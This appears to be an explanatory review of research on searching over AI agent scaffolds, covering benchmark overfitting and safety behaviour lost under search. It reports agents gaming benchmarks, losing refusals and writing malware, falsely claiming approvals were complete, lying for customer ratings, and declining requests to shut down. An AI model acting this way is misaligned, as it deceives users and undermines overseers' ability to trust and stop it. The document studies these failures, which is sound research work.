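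$$S(\hat H)-S(H_0) = \underbrace{S(\hat H)-S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{S(H_0^{\text{scale}})-S(H_0)}_{\text{extra computation}} + \underbrace{S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})-S(H_0^{\text{scale}})}_{\text{remainder}}$$

On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. General improvement accounted for at most the remainder, since the check may have missed some shortcuts.

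The 54% figure varies widely by benchmark. On average, overfitting explains about 85% of the gain on LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, but only about 3% on SWE-bench and CREATE, a test of creative association. This fits the gaming view, which requires that satisfying the score be easier than doing the task, as it was on LiveMath and ALFWorld but mostly not on SWE-bench.

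In LiveMath, 21 of the 35 search questions included an option saying that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. That option was always the right answer, and all three search methods found this pattern. The held-out questions have the same pattern. The smallest model with its evolved scaffold correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that included the option, but only 22 of the other 71. An ordinary held-out test would have made the scaffold appear to improve the model's mathematics.

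The ALFWorld results were even more misleading. For the smallest model, the search produced a 503-line program that never called the model and solved every task used in the search from built-in lists of where objects usually are. The evolved scaffolds also did almost perfectly on held-out tasks, including kinds of chore that the search had not used. Ding and colleagues suspect that the editor, Claude Opus 4.8, had learned the benchmark in training. Such a program might fail on reworded chores because it matches fixed phrases.

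Outside ALFWorld, the gain on held-out tasks was smaller than the gain on the search set in 13 of 15 cases, and less than half as large in 8. In 4 of the 15, the evolved scaffold did worse than the starting one on held-out tasks. Two of those 4 cases were on SWE-bench, where the audit had found no shortcut. The search-set gains in those two cases, 8.3 and 12.5 points, look like luck or accidental fit, as the undirected-edit view predicts.

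### Repeated runs

Evidence from repeated searches is scarce because a single search costs so much. Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM three times on Polyglot, and the final scores averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 38.0% in their main results was not unusually lucky. In Rong He's simulation of undirected edits, the DGM's SWE-bench results spanned 28 points. If Polyglot searches varied that much, three scores this close together would occur less than 10% of the time. This is weak evidence against the view that the DGM's edits are undirected, because the benchmarks differ and there were only three runs.

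Agreement between the three searches is weak evidence of how good each winner is, because luck inflates the top score in all of them. Only a fresh test of the same agent can remove that bias. On a 60-task set, one task solved by chance adds 1.7 points, so a few lucky tasks can decide which of two agents looks better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from small subsets and few independent searches.

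### The faults in SWE-bench Verified

Much of this evidence rests on SWE-bench Verified (which Zhang and colleagues call SWE-bench), a set of 500 human-checked tasks from 12 Python projects. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped using the benchmark. Epoch AI, which tracks scores on the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

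OpenAI audited the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. At least 16% of the whole benchmark therefore has faulty tests. These lower the scores of both starting and evolved agents, so they need not distort a comparison between them, but they limit how much any scaffold can raise a strong model's score. Claude Opus 4.6 already solved 74.2% of tasks in Lin and colleagues' experiments, so its small gain may be partly due to faulty tests rather than the scaffold being of little use to it.

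OpenAI also found that models had learned from the problems and their solutions during training, which is a more serious fault for claims about skill. A model that has seen a fix may reproduce it without working it out, and a scaffold that gives the model more attempts gives it more chances to remember. A search would reward this just as it would reward better debugging, and the gain would shrink on code the model had never seen. Zhang and colleagues chose Polyglot partly because models are less likely to have trained on it. The SWE-bench agent roughly doubled the starting score on Polyglot, so memory of SWE-bench fixes cannot explain all of its improvement.

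OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. One of Liu and colleagues' two transferred scaffolds did worse on it. Several searches published since February 2026 still use the older benchmark.

A scaffold that transfers well may still lack a quality that neither benchmark measures, such as security. SWE-bench and Polyglot both run tests on the code an agent submits, so a repair that works but opens a security hole can pass on either. A scaffold that made such repairs more common could look robust in every comparison above. Liu and colleagues did not audit their evolved agents for bias or safety, and they warn that the agents may retain insecure habits from the underlying models and public code.

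## What happens to safety behaviour that the score leaves out

A reviewer could find insecure code in the work an agent submits. Other safety behaviour doesn't show up in a benchmark run because no task calls for it. No SWE-bench task involves writing malware, so an agent that would refuse to write it can get the same score as one that would comply. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of scaffolds, lists improvement without regressions, or losses of abilities the agent already had, among the field's open problems.

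An agent's safety behaviour comes from its scaffold and its model's weights. The scaffold's part is code or text, such as a permission check or an instruction to ask before spending money, and an edit can delete it. The weights' part comes from developers training the model to refuse certain requests. A scaffold search doesn't change the weights, so it can't remove that training. It can still change the text around a request, or how the scaffold chooses among several answers, so that fewer refusals reach the user.

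### Three ways to lose a confirmation step

A coding agent's scaffold might ask the user to confirm any command that deletes files. Each question would use some of the agent's limited time and so lower task completion by a point or two. A search could lose this step by accident, because it lowers the score, or through a habit the agent learns on other tasks.

Edits would sometimes remove the confirmation step by accident even if the step did not lower the score. For example, an edit that reorganises the code for running commands might leave out the call to the confirmation function. If every edit had a 2% chance of doing this, the step would survive 30 successive edits about 55% of the time ($0.98^{30}$). A bigger archive would not improve those odds, since the search does not favour agents that still have the step. Accidental damage is probably common, since a typical edit in the DGM's main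 run broke several tasks that the parent agent had solved. Unlike the loss of a confirmation step, that damage showed up in the score.

Because the step lowers the score, selection can favour agents without it. Rong He put the noise in one of the DGM's scores at about 2.3 points. At that level, a child that differs from its parent only in lacking the step would outscore it about 62% of the time if the step lowers the score by one point, and 73% of the time if it lowers it by two. Any single comparison is close to chance, and a developer reading the scores would probably not notice the difference. But every edit that removes the step gets this advantage, and any edit that restores it is at a disadvantage.

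An agent can learn a habit that bypasses the confirmation step, even if the step's code never changes. On coding tasks, the agent might find that it finishes more work when it doesn't stop to ask, and save a note to treat a clear request as permission. That is reasonable advice for fixing a bug in a test folder. But if the same agent later looks after someone's family photographs, the note still applies, and the agent may tell the confirmation function that the user has already agreed.

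Restoring the step in the final agent would help show which of these had happened. If the step was lost by accident, the score would stay the same. If selection removed it because it lowered the score, the score would fall by a point or two. If a habit was responsible, the step would still be in the code, and deleting the saved note would bring back the old behaviour.

### Refusals after memory and workflow evolution

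*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured refusals before and after several kinds of self-improvement. One experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent that works through problems, summarises the strategies that helped, and reads the summaries before attempting new ones. The model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, stayed frozen. The agent went through three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, none related to safety.

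Shao and colleagues then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, covering viruses, ransomware and six other categories. GPT-4o rated each reply on a scale from clear refusal to fully working malware. Without the memories, the model refused 99.4% of the requests, and 0.6% of the attacks succeeded. With them, it refused 54.4%, and 20.6% of the attacks succeeded. The remaining quarter of the replies were probably incomplete or irrelevant code.

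The two prompts differed in more than the memories, however. The first told the model, in a single sentence, that it was a helpful coding assistant. The second added the strategies and memories, and also told the model that it could learn from earlier successes and use them to complete the current task. The added content, the framing or the length of the prompt could have lowered the refusal rate. Giving the model an equally long set of unrelated notes would help separate these explanations. The framing does seem to matter, because refusals rose to 66.9% when Shao and colleagues told the model to treat the memories as references and make its own decision.

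Their workflow experiment used AFlow, the tree search described earlier. They ran it for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with Qwen2.5-72B as the model. The search began with a workflow that made one call to the model. They then gave the same 160 requests to the resulting workflow that scored best on HumanEval's test problems.

| Experiment | Measure | Before | After | After, with a cautionary prompt |
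|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The winning workflow generates three answers independently, and in an ensemble step the model then chooses one. This is a sensible way to discard a bad attempt at a programming problem. But Shao and colleagues found that when the request was for malware, the model could choose the more detailed answer even when it was more dangerous. In one case, it chose a program that really contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message to simulate the contact.

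As a rough calculation, if each attempt refused 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the ensemble step chose a refusal only when all three attempts were refusals, the workflow would refuse 4.8% of the time. The measured rate was 5.6%, but the match may be a coincidence. Shao and colleagues used a low randomness setting, which tends to make repeated answers to the same request similar, leaving the ensemble step little to choose between. AFlow can also rewrite prompts, so a change in wording may have contributed to the drop in refusals. The cautionary prompt, which told the ensemble step to pay attention to safety, recovered only a small part of the loss.

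HumanEval contains no requests for malware, so refusing them could not have lowered the original workflow's score. The search presumably kept the ensemble step because it helped with programming, and the lost refusals were a side effect. The AFlow result is therefore an example of a useful step doing harm in a new context. The best DGM agent also generates several solutions and uses a model to pick one, so it could have the same weakness.

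The memory experiment tests agent search less directly because SE-Agent kept adding to one agent's experience instead of choosing among competing designs. It shows that text which helps with coding can weaken refusals, but not that a search would favour such text over safer text that helped just as much.

### When careful behaviour lowers the score

Shao and colleagues also tested a memory system from AgentNet, which stores records of past successes and failures and retrieves the relevant ones for each new request. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with three past successes and three past failures. Sometimes the action with the best record was wrong for the new request. In one case, a medical agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths.

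Across the models, agents with these memories acted against the interests of the user or the business in an average of 71.8% of cases, and never did so without them. Telling the agents to treat the memories only as references cut the rate to 51.4%. Shao and colleagues chose the histories to be misleading, so the 71.8% measures how easily a bad record sways an agent and is weak evidence of how often agents build up such records themselves.

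A simulation of customer service partly addresses that gap. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, played both the customers and the service agent, and the agent saved every rating it received. The agent's behaviour on ten test requests was stable for the first 50 rounds, then suddenly became much worse at round 60. The logs show that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between those rounds and received a high rating for it. After that, it treated refunds as the way to please customers.

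In this kind of system, careful behaviour can directly lower the score, for example when a confirmation step takes up time. The conflict is explicit in the instructions that Shao and colleagues publish for one simulated customer, who wants features that the drone for sale lacks and must give a high rating only if the sales agent lies about them. An agent that learns from such ratings will learn to lie, even without an accidental edit.

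### Rules that spread to the wrong tasks

In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) looked for lessons that help with one task and cause harm in another. Their agent is a personal assistant to a fictional user, with access to 89 files, including email, calendars, bank records and health information. The benchmark has 48 sequences of tasks, one for each combination of scaffold part (three), area of life (four) and kind of harm (four).

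Each sequence starts with five ordinary requests, called evolution tasks. A language-model judge tells the agent whether it completed the task, and the agent can try up to three times. During these tasks, the agent may make lasting changes to one part of its scaffold: its standing instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills. It then takes five safety tests, during which it can no longer edit itself. The judge also scores safety, but the agent never receives that score, so its updates respond only to task success. A paired agent with the same model takes the safety tests without having made any changes. Das and colleagues ran every sequence with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, for a total of 720 safety tests.

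The evolved agents behaved unsafely in 316 of the 720 tests (43.9%), while the paired agents did so in none. The evolved agents also completed more of the tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%.

The benchmark searches for failures and keeps the ones it finds, so these figures don't show how often self-editing makes an agent unsafe. For each sequence, a language model writes 12 candidate safety tests, and the program keeps five that the paired agent passes. It then rewrites each test up to five times, looking for a version that the evolved agent fails and the paired agent still passes. Another judge checks whether the failure follows from something the evolved agent changed in its scaffold. The paired agents' perfect record therefore results from how Das and colleagues built the tests, and the 43.9% is closer to a measure of how often the search succeeded. They compare the process to red teaming,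 in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and warn that the cases may not be representative.

Including the rejected versions of the tests gives a less one-sided picture. Across all versions, the evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the paired, unmodified agents failed 833 (24.3%). Only the evolved agent failed in 514 cases, and only the unmodified agent failed in 242. So the unmodified agents were far from safe, and evolution sometimes helped. This comparison is still biased towards finding harm from evolution, because the program was rewriting the tests to make the evolved agent fail. Das and colleagues report a tiny probability of so large a gap arising by chance, but their calculation treats the versions as independent samples, although many are rewrites of one another.

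The benchmark does show how such failures come about, because Das and colleagues publish some of the rules that the agents wrote. After doing some administrative work, one Kimi agent wrote a rule to respond to "Approval needed" by assuming "standard delegation thresholds". Later, when the user asked for an email about a purchase that was still pending, the agent wrote that internal approvals were complete. The rule probably saved time on the tasks where the agent learned it, and then led the agent to skip the confirmation step and assume approval instead of asking the user.

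Another agent saved a rule to include full insurance identifiers in all benefits paperwork. In the safety test, it put insurance and bank account numbers in a casual note telling a friend that the user might be late for dinner. The test prompt included a request for this information, including "the specific banking details", which the paired agent had resisted. Some users would want an assistant to do as they ask with their own information. The approval case is more serious because nobody had asked the agent to claim that approvals were complete.

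At least one rule seems to have arisen because a judge marked down an answer for honestly admitting gaps. After failing that task, a Kimi agent recorded the lesson that it should present reconstructed information confidently and leave out notes about missing evidence. The agent later presented guesses about a client workshop as commitments, although it mentioned that it had found no minutes of the meeting.

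Changes to tools and skills led to failures in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for standing instructions and 37.1% for memory. After one such change, a tool removed sensitive details only when the agent requested it, when it should have done so by default. Such a change is hard to spot from the agent's behaviour before the harm occurs. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and flags plans that seem risky. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those that followed changes to tools, where the reasoning can look harmless even though the code is faulty. The tests all came from searches aimed at particular models, so the ranking of the three parts may not hold elsewhere.

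Shao and colleagues describe a similar fault in a tool that an agent wrote to remove personal details from customer records. The tool removed names and telephone numbers, which was all the task required. When the agent reused it on medical records, it left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. The tool would have passed a test based on the original task.

### A search in which gaming fell

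Unscored behaviour doesn't always get worse. Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI built AIDE², a system that searches over agents that do machine-learning research. Its agents became less prone to gaming on a kind of task that the search never used.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task, such as training a model or speeding up an algorithm. It tries successive versions of the code, guided by a public score, until it has used up a fixed budget, and then submits one solution. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system grades each rewrite by the average score of its submitted solutions across all tasks, measured on private data that the research agent never sees. It keeps a rewrite only if the grade beats the best so far.

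Keeping the private grade separate from the public score matters because an agent can raise its public score in ways that don't hold up elsewhere, for example by fitting a model too closely to the public data. A search that chose agents by public score would favour those that did this well, while a private grade gives them no extra credit for it. Srikanth and colleagues found that about a quarter of the working rewrites they rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a search that relied on that score could have accepted them.

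The main run lasted eight days, tested 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE-human, an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The research agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude Opus 4.7, running in AIDE-human, wrote the rewrites. Of two more runs, one accepted two rewrites and the other accepted four.

To test for gaming, Srikanth and colleagues used KernelBench, where agents write fast replacements for kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic in a neural network. The agent sees how fast its kernel runs by itself. The researchers then trained a complete model with the kernel and measured how much of the speed-up remained. They tested 38 pairs of kernel and model, and counted a pair as gaming if the kernel was more than 2% faster by itself but either crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up.

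| Agent | Gaming on kernel tasks | ALE-Bench (algorithm contests) | MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | FML-Bench (research code) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| After rewrite 47 | 39% | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| After rewrite 85 | 32% | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| AIDE-human | 39% | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

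Gaming fell from about 21 of the 38 cases to 12. If the cases were independent, that drop would be roughly two standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but not negligible explanation. The same kernel may appear with more than one model, which would make the evidence somewhat weaker. The final agent's lead over AIDE-human is three cases, which could easily be due to chance.

The definition of gaming here covers both kernels that exploit a quirk of the speed test and kernels that the agent honestly expected to work but that failed in a real model. A better engineer would produce fewer of both, and the other columns suggest that these agents became better engineers. The fall in gaming may therefore be another measure of the same improvement.

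Srikanth and colleagues say that their results do not identify which rewrites reduced the gaming, but they point to a few candidates in the final agent. One is a line in every prompt for writing code, which reminds the model that hidden data will determine the score and tells it to prefer solutions that generalise. This seems the most likely explanation because it directly addresses the weakness that the kernel test measures. Another rewrite asks the model to try again when it returns almost no code. A third penalises solutions with unusually high scores, in case they were lucky, but the researchers replayed the runs and found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose. Removing each rewrite in turn and repeating the kernel test would show which ones matter.

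On one task, the private scoring program crashed if a single test case failed, and the final agent contains a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the search repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. But the repair probably raised the agent's grade on that task, so selection would have favoured it whatever its purpose. The patch also shows that code inside the agent could affect how the private scoring ran, and a harmful patch might have used the same access.

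The search's other gains came from ordinary engineering. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and put its entire history into every prompt, so prompts sometimes grew too long for the model to read. The final agent switches between five general strategies, returns regularly to the best solution with a different strategy, and reads a short summary of the history. Its gains on the algorithm and machine-learning contests also appeared with two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, although the gain with Fable 5 on the machine-learning contests was within the margin of error.

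Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether the agent from rewrite 47 was better than AIDE-human at running the outer loop. Each agent ran three searches of 50 rounds from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the agent from rewrite 47 and 0.782 for AIDE-human, and the researchers consider the test inconclusive.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

The clearest difference between AIDE² and AFlow is in what their scoring could detect. In AIDE², a solution that did well only on the public score received a poor private grade, and agents that tended to produce such solutions lost to those that didn't. Srikanth and colleagues describe gaming as something the loop never explicitly optimised for. That is true of the kernel tasks, but the private grade penalised a closely related weakness throughout the run. In AFlow, a drop in refusals could not change any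 score on HumanEval.

Hidden tests alone are therefore not enough. Shao and colleagues chose their AFlow workflow by its results on HumanEval problems that were not used to guide the search, and it still lost most of its refusals. Extra programming problems can show that a workflow has memorised the old ones, but they don't measure whether it has become more willing to write malware.

Gaming and refusal also relate differently to skill. A research agent that games less does its job better, since its solutions work outside the test, while an agent that refuses a request leaves the job undone. Edits that make an agent more thorough and more determined to deliver a complete answer could plausibly reduce both gaming and refusals. The final AIDE² agent might therefore refuse fewer harmful requests than the first one did, and the kernel test would not show it.

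How much each change was checked probably matters too. AIDE² tested each rewrite on tasks from three fields and rejected more than 90% of them. In SEABench, a rule took effect once the agent had written it, with no prior test on other kinds of work. A rule such as "assume approval" might have done badly on a wider set of tasks, but only if some of them penalised an assistant for wrongly assuming approval.

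Part of the contrast comes from the different test methods. Srikanth and colleagues ran every agent on the same 38 cases, while Das and colleagues rewrote their tests until the evolved agent failed or the attempts ran out. A search for failures among the AIDE² agents would probably find some, and a fixed set of everyday requests might show fewer problems in the SEABench agents than one would expect from the 43.9% figure.

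None of these experiments isolates accidental loss. Doing so would require a safety feature that doesn't affect the score and a record of when each agent in a lineage lost it. The published archives of earlier searches would allow this. Researchers could put the same confirmation step into a starting agent, run the search several times, and count how many agents still had it after each round, both among the top scorers and among the rest. A higher rate of loss among the top scorers would suggest selection, and a similar rate in both groups would suggest accident. Researchers could also give these agents Shao and colleagues' requests for malware to see whether refusals, which depend on the frozen model as well as the scaffold, disappear at the same rate.

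## Whether search favours agents that keep going

On most benchmarks, an agent loses points if it pauses for confirmation, stops to ask a person for help, or gives up, because an unfinished task scores zero and nobody is there to answer a question. It therefore seems that a search will gradually produce agents that don't stop. Whether that is worrying depends on what "don't stop" means, because people use the word "persistence" for three different things.

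Task persistence means continuing to work on a task, for example by retrying, instead of stopping or returning nothing. A search can select for persistence directly, since it often raises the score.

An agent can also persist by staying in the archive, where the search can keep using it as a parent. In this sense, the search selects for whatever its rules for admitting agents and choosing parents require, which may have little to do with how the agent handles a task.

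Goal persistence means continuing to pursue an aim when the context changes or someone tells the agent to stop. If a benchmark's tasks never include an instruction to stop, the benchmark doesn't score how the agent responds to one, so a search could change that behaviour only indirectly.

### The value of one more attempt

Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and that the agent can tell when it has succeeded. An agent that allows itself up to $n$ attempts solves the task with probability

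$$1-(1-0.3)^n$$

which is 0.30, 0.51, 0.66, 0.76 and 0.83 for one to five attempts. If effort costs nothing in the score, the agent with the higher limit always has the higher expected score, so selection always favours the agent that stops later.

The advantage shrinks quickly, though. The second attempt adds 21 points, the fifth adds 7, and the tenth adds 1.2. On a search set of 60 tasks, 1.2 points is less than one task, and noise in the scores would usually hide it. Selection would therefore push agents from one attempt to several but have little effect beyond that. Whether the limit ended up at 10 or 30 would depend mostly on which edits the language model happened to propose.

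The example also assumes that the agent recognises success. An agent that can't tell good attempts from bad ones and submits its latest has a success rate of 0.30 however many attempts it makes. Most real agents are somewhere in between. If the agent's check accepts every correct solution but also one in five wrong solutions, and the agent submits the first solution that passes, its success rates with one to five attempts are 0.30, 0.47, 0.56, 0.61 and 0.64, and can't exceed 0.68 with any number of attempts. For an agent that makes three attempts, a perfect check would raise the success rate slightly more than two extra attempts would.

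Real attempts aren't independent either, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. In the Terminal-Bench comparison by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, the models solved 67.6% of tasks in one attempt. If every attempt at every task had that chance of success, they would solve 99.6% within five attempts. They actually solved 82.0%, so the extra attempts added less than half the gain that the simple formula predicts.

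### Retries in the agents that searches produce

The DGM moved in the direction expected from the example. Its first agent made one attempt at each task. One of the edits that led to the best SWE-bench agent added the retry after an empty submission, which stopped at the first usable change. A later edit made the scaffold collect up to three usable solutions within three attempts, so the best SWE-bench agent always makes three attempts, even when its first solution passes all the tests it runs. The best Polyglot agent, which came from a separate search, also has a limit of three attempts but stops once its tests pass.

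Neither limit is high, although a fourth attempt would be worth 10 points under the ideal conditions of the example. One reason may be that 80 rounds of search leave few chances to try a higher number. Another is that Zhang and colleagues put a strict time limit on every run, and their diagnosis prompt bans open-ended loops because these can leave the agent stuck. They also report that their better agents cost more to run than the first, although some expensive agents scored lower than cheaper ones.

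Persistence features may appear even when no benchmark score favours them. *SelfSearch* (2026) describes a search for self-improving agents that runs without a reward. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the first change in one of its two lineages was "Plan revision and failure recovery". After ten generations, that lineage solved 75.0% of the SWE-bench Verified test tasks, the same as the starting agent. One lineage is weak evidence, but it suggests that language models tend to propose recovery features even without a reward. If so, finding such a feature in an agent produced by search doesn't show that selection favoured it.

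*Learning from Research* (2026) cites evaluations in which searches get stuck making similar small edits, such as adding rounds of verification or more proposals from several agents. These edits can increase computation while other kinds of improvement go unexplored. Selection may favour them because extra effort is an easy way to gain points, or the models making the edits may tend to propose them anyway.

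### The goals that the DGM's designers named

The DGM's designers also asked for persistence directly. On SWE-bench, if at least 10% of the parent's tasks ended with an empty patch, meaning that the agent submitted no code change, there is a 25% chance that the search assigns the goal "solve empty patches" instead of basing the edit on a failed task. Two other goals cover randomness in the model's output and conversations that grow too long for the model to read. The goal about empty patches may have prompted the retry edit, in which case the designers deserve part of the credit for it.

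The search assigns these goals at random among eligible parents, so Rong He could test whether they had the intended effect. He first looked at the children that worked and attempted at least 50 tasks. All eight with the empty-patch goal returned fewer empty answers than their parents. Their rate of empty answers fell by an average of 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for children produced by other edits.

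This comparison leaves out the children that didn't survive, and the goal may affect which ones do. If a goal leads to ambitious edits that often break the agent, the few survivors will look unusually good. So He also counted the failed attempts. With the goal, 8 of 25 attempts produced a working child with fewer empty answers, compared with 22 of 101 without it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large (10 percentage points) about one time in five (p = 0.21).

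For the goal about long conversations, looking only at the surviving children is misleading. Every surviving child reached the length limit on a smaller share of tasks than its parent did, but only 18% of attempts with this goal produced a working child that got as far as 50 tasks, compared with 40% of other attempts. Over all attempts, the goal's advantage was 3 points (p = 0.36).

Edits with a named goal also had about the same effect on the score as other edits, changing it by an average of 0.34 points across the three SWE-bench runs, compared with 0.33. Part of the reason may be that an agent can go from returning nothing to returning wrong answers. If an edit turns empty answers into real attempts on 10% of tasks, and a fifth of those attempts succeed, the score rises by only 2 points, about as much as the noise in one measurement. The other four-fifths are wrong patches, which score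 the same as empty ones but are worse for a user, who has to read them to find out that they are wrong.

### Staying in the archive

A DGM child enters the archive only if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase. This survival test selects for designs that keep the ability to edit themselves, which may be why viability rose during the main run.

The test doesn't select for a wish to continue, because a child passes it by editing code on benchmark tasks, and a child with no preference about its own future can do this as well as one that wants to survive. Wanting to survive wouldn't help much anyway, because the archive and the rules for choosing parents are outside the code an agent can edit. The DGM also never removes an agent it has admitted, so an archived agent faces no later threat to avoid.

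The parent rule works against agents with many working children, because it divides an agent's chance of being a parent by one plus its number of working children. Broken children don't count, so an agent whose children all fail keeps its full chance of being chosen again. This partly offsets the advantage that the admission test gives to designs that are easy to edit.

The situation would change if agents could edit these rules, which Zhang and colleagues propose as future work because a fixed archive procedure might limit how fast the system can improve. An edit that made the program choose its own descendants more often would then spread through the archive even if the program solved no more tasks. The program wouldn't need to express a wish to survive, any more than a gene does. But the search would be selecting for staying in the population regardless of task performance, which the present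 DGM does not do.

### Where stopping early pays

The argument that search removes early stopping has three premises: stopping lowers the score, the scaffold controls when the agent stops (so children inherit the behaviour), and the search favours high scores. The first premise holds on SWE-bench Verified partly because people had filtered out the unsolvable tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmark for that reason, to avoid wasting computation on such tasks. OpenAI's audit later found faulty tests in it, but giving up earns nothing on a faulty task either. An agent that always submits something therefore never scores lower than one that sometimes gives up.

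A time limit can make stopping worthwhile. The DGM's best SWE-bench agent restores the project to its original state before each new attempt and puts its best solution back only after the last one. If time ran out during the third attempt, the agent would probably lose a good solution it had already found. Suppose each attempt in the retry example takes ten minutes and the time limit is 25. An agent that always makes three attempts would score 0, while one that makes at most two would score 0.51. An agent that makes up to three attempts but stops when it succeeds would also score 0.51, because it starts the third only when the first two have failed. Tight limits therefore favour agents that recognise when they are done. A penalty for each attempt also makes the best number of attempts finite.

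The benefit of stopping is clearest when some tasks are impossible. In *HERA*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a search in which half of the tasks had no solution. They built the tasks in pairs with the same request. The agent can complete the request in one version, but a change to the data, tools or constraints makes it impossible in the other. The right response to the impossible version is to stop, which the researchers call abstention.

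The search began with 20 pairs and a simple tool-using agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna. In each round, a program looked for patterns in the agent's failures, and the patterns it found guided edits to the scaffold and the design of new pairs. The search accepted a new batch of pairs only if the agent wrongly carried on in enough of the impossible versions. It ended with 50 pairs.

The search compared scaffolds on a fixed validation set using two measures: the share of impossible tasks on which the agent correctly stopped, and the share of pairs in which it got both versions right. It adopted a new scaffold only if neither measure fell and at least one rose. An agent that gave up on every task would score 100% on the first measure but 0% on the second, so its scaffold would not be adopted.

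The researchers then tested the result on 60 new pairs from subject areas that the search hadn't used.

| Measure on 60 new pairs | Starting scaffold | Final scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Stops on the impossible version | 61.7% | 83.3% |
| Completes the possible version | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| Gets both versions right | 48.3% | 70.0% |

After the search, the agent stopped correctly on 13 more tasks, which is unlikely to be luck. It also completed five more tasks, which could be luck, but there is no sign that it learned to stop by giving up on work it could do. Before the search, it failed to stop correctly on 38% of the impossible tasks, so a reluctance to stop can come from the model and a plain scaffold without any selection.

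The results differ because the scores reward different things. On a benchmark where half the tasks are impossible, an agent that completes 68% of the others scores highest if it stops as soon as it thinks a task is more than about 41% likely to be impossible. On a benchmark with no impossible tasks, the same agent should never stop.

The final scaffold also made 19 other models better at stopping, by 15.3 points on average, with no further tuning. This supports the premise that a scaffold can carry stopping behaviour from one agent to the next. It also means that a search on solvable tasks could remove the behaviour. Researchers could test this by running a search with only the possible versions of the tasks and then testing the winner on the impossible ones. Luo and colleagues call optimising scaffolds for abstention "largely unexplored".

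### Asking for help and obeying an instruction to stop

There is no known published measurement of whether searched agents ask for help, or obey an instruction to stop, more or less often than the designs they started from. Selection probably affects the two behaviours differently. On SWE-bench, an agent that ends its run with a question and no patch scores zero, so the search penalises asking for help. Nobody tells the agent to stop during a benchmark run, so obedience does not affect the score. The argument that stopping loses points therefore applies to giving up and asking for help, but not directly to obedience.

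The closest evidence on whether agents obey requests to stop comes from scaffolds that people built. Safety researchers have argued since at least 2008 that capable agents may resist being shut down, because an agent can't achieve its aim once it is switched off. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recordings of agents at work. It cut each recording at ten points, added one of six requests to stop, and asked a model to continue. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine. Seven models each went through 50 recordings from each of three sources, for 63,000 tests in total.

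The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. Most of the failures came from a few models. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, while four of the seven models never exceeded 1.1% on either benchmark.

Between 12% and 26% of the failing responses gave the priority of the task as the reason. Some models treated the request to stop as a deadline. When told that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, Kimi K3 replied that it had to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. Another model categorised the stated reasons, which may not be the real causes of the behaviour.

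Obedience can also depend heavily on the scaffold. In earlier runs, Biyani and colleagues gave the models the same requests as plain text, with no trusted operator and no signature to check. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Fable 5 failed to comply 23.0% of the time in these runs, compared with 0% in the later ones, and Qwen failed 47.5% of the time, compared with 11.7%. Ignoring a plain-text request is sometimes sensible, because it could come from an attacker. In a separate test, the researchers hid stop requests in files that the agents read. The agents should have carried on, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. A search that rewarded stopping whoever made the request would favour agents that anyone could halt by planting a message.

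A search can edit the part of the scaffold that handles requests to stop, and its loss wouldn't show up in coding benchmark scores. Ordinary code that retries a task could also interfere with such requests. The DGM's best agent makes three attempts, each in a new conversation. If a user told the model to stop during the first attempt and it did, the scaffold would still start a second, in which the model would have no record of the instruction. The agent would seem to defy the user, although the model had obeyed and no part of the program aimed to continue. This is a prediction from the published code, since the DGM's agents never received such an instruction.

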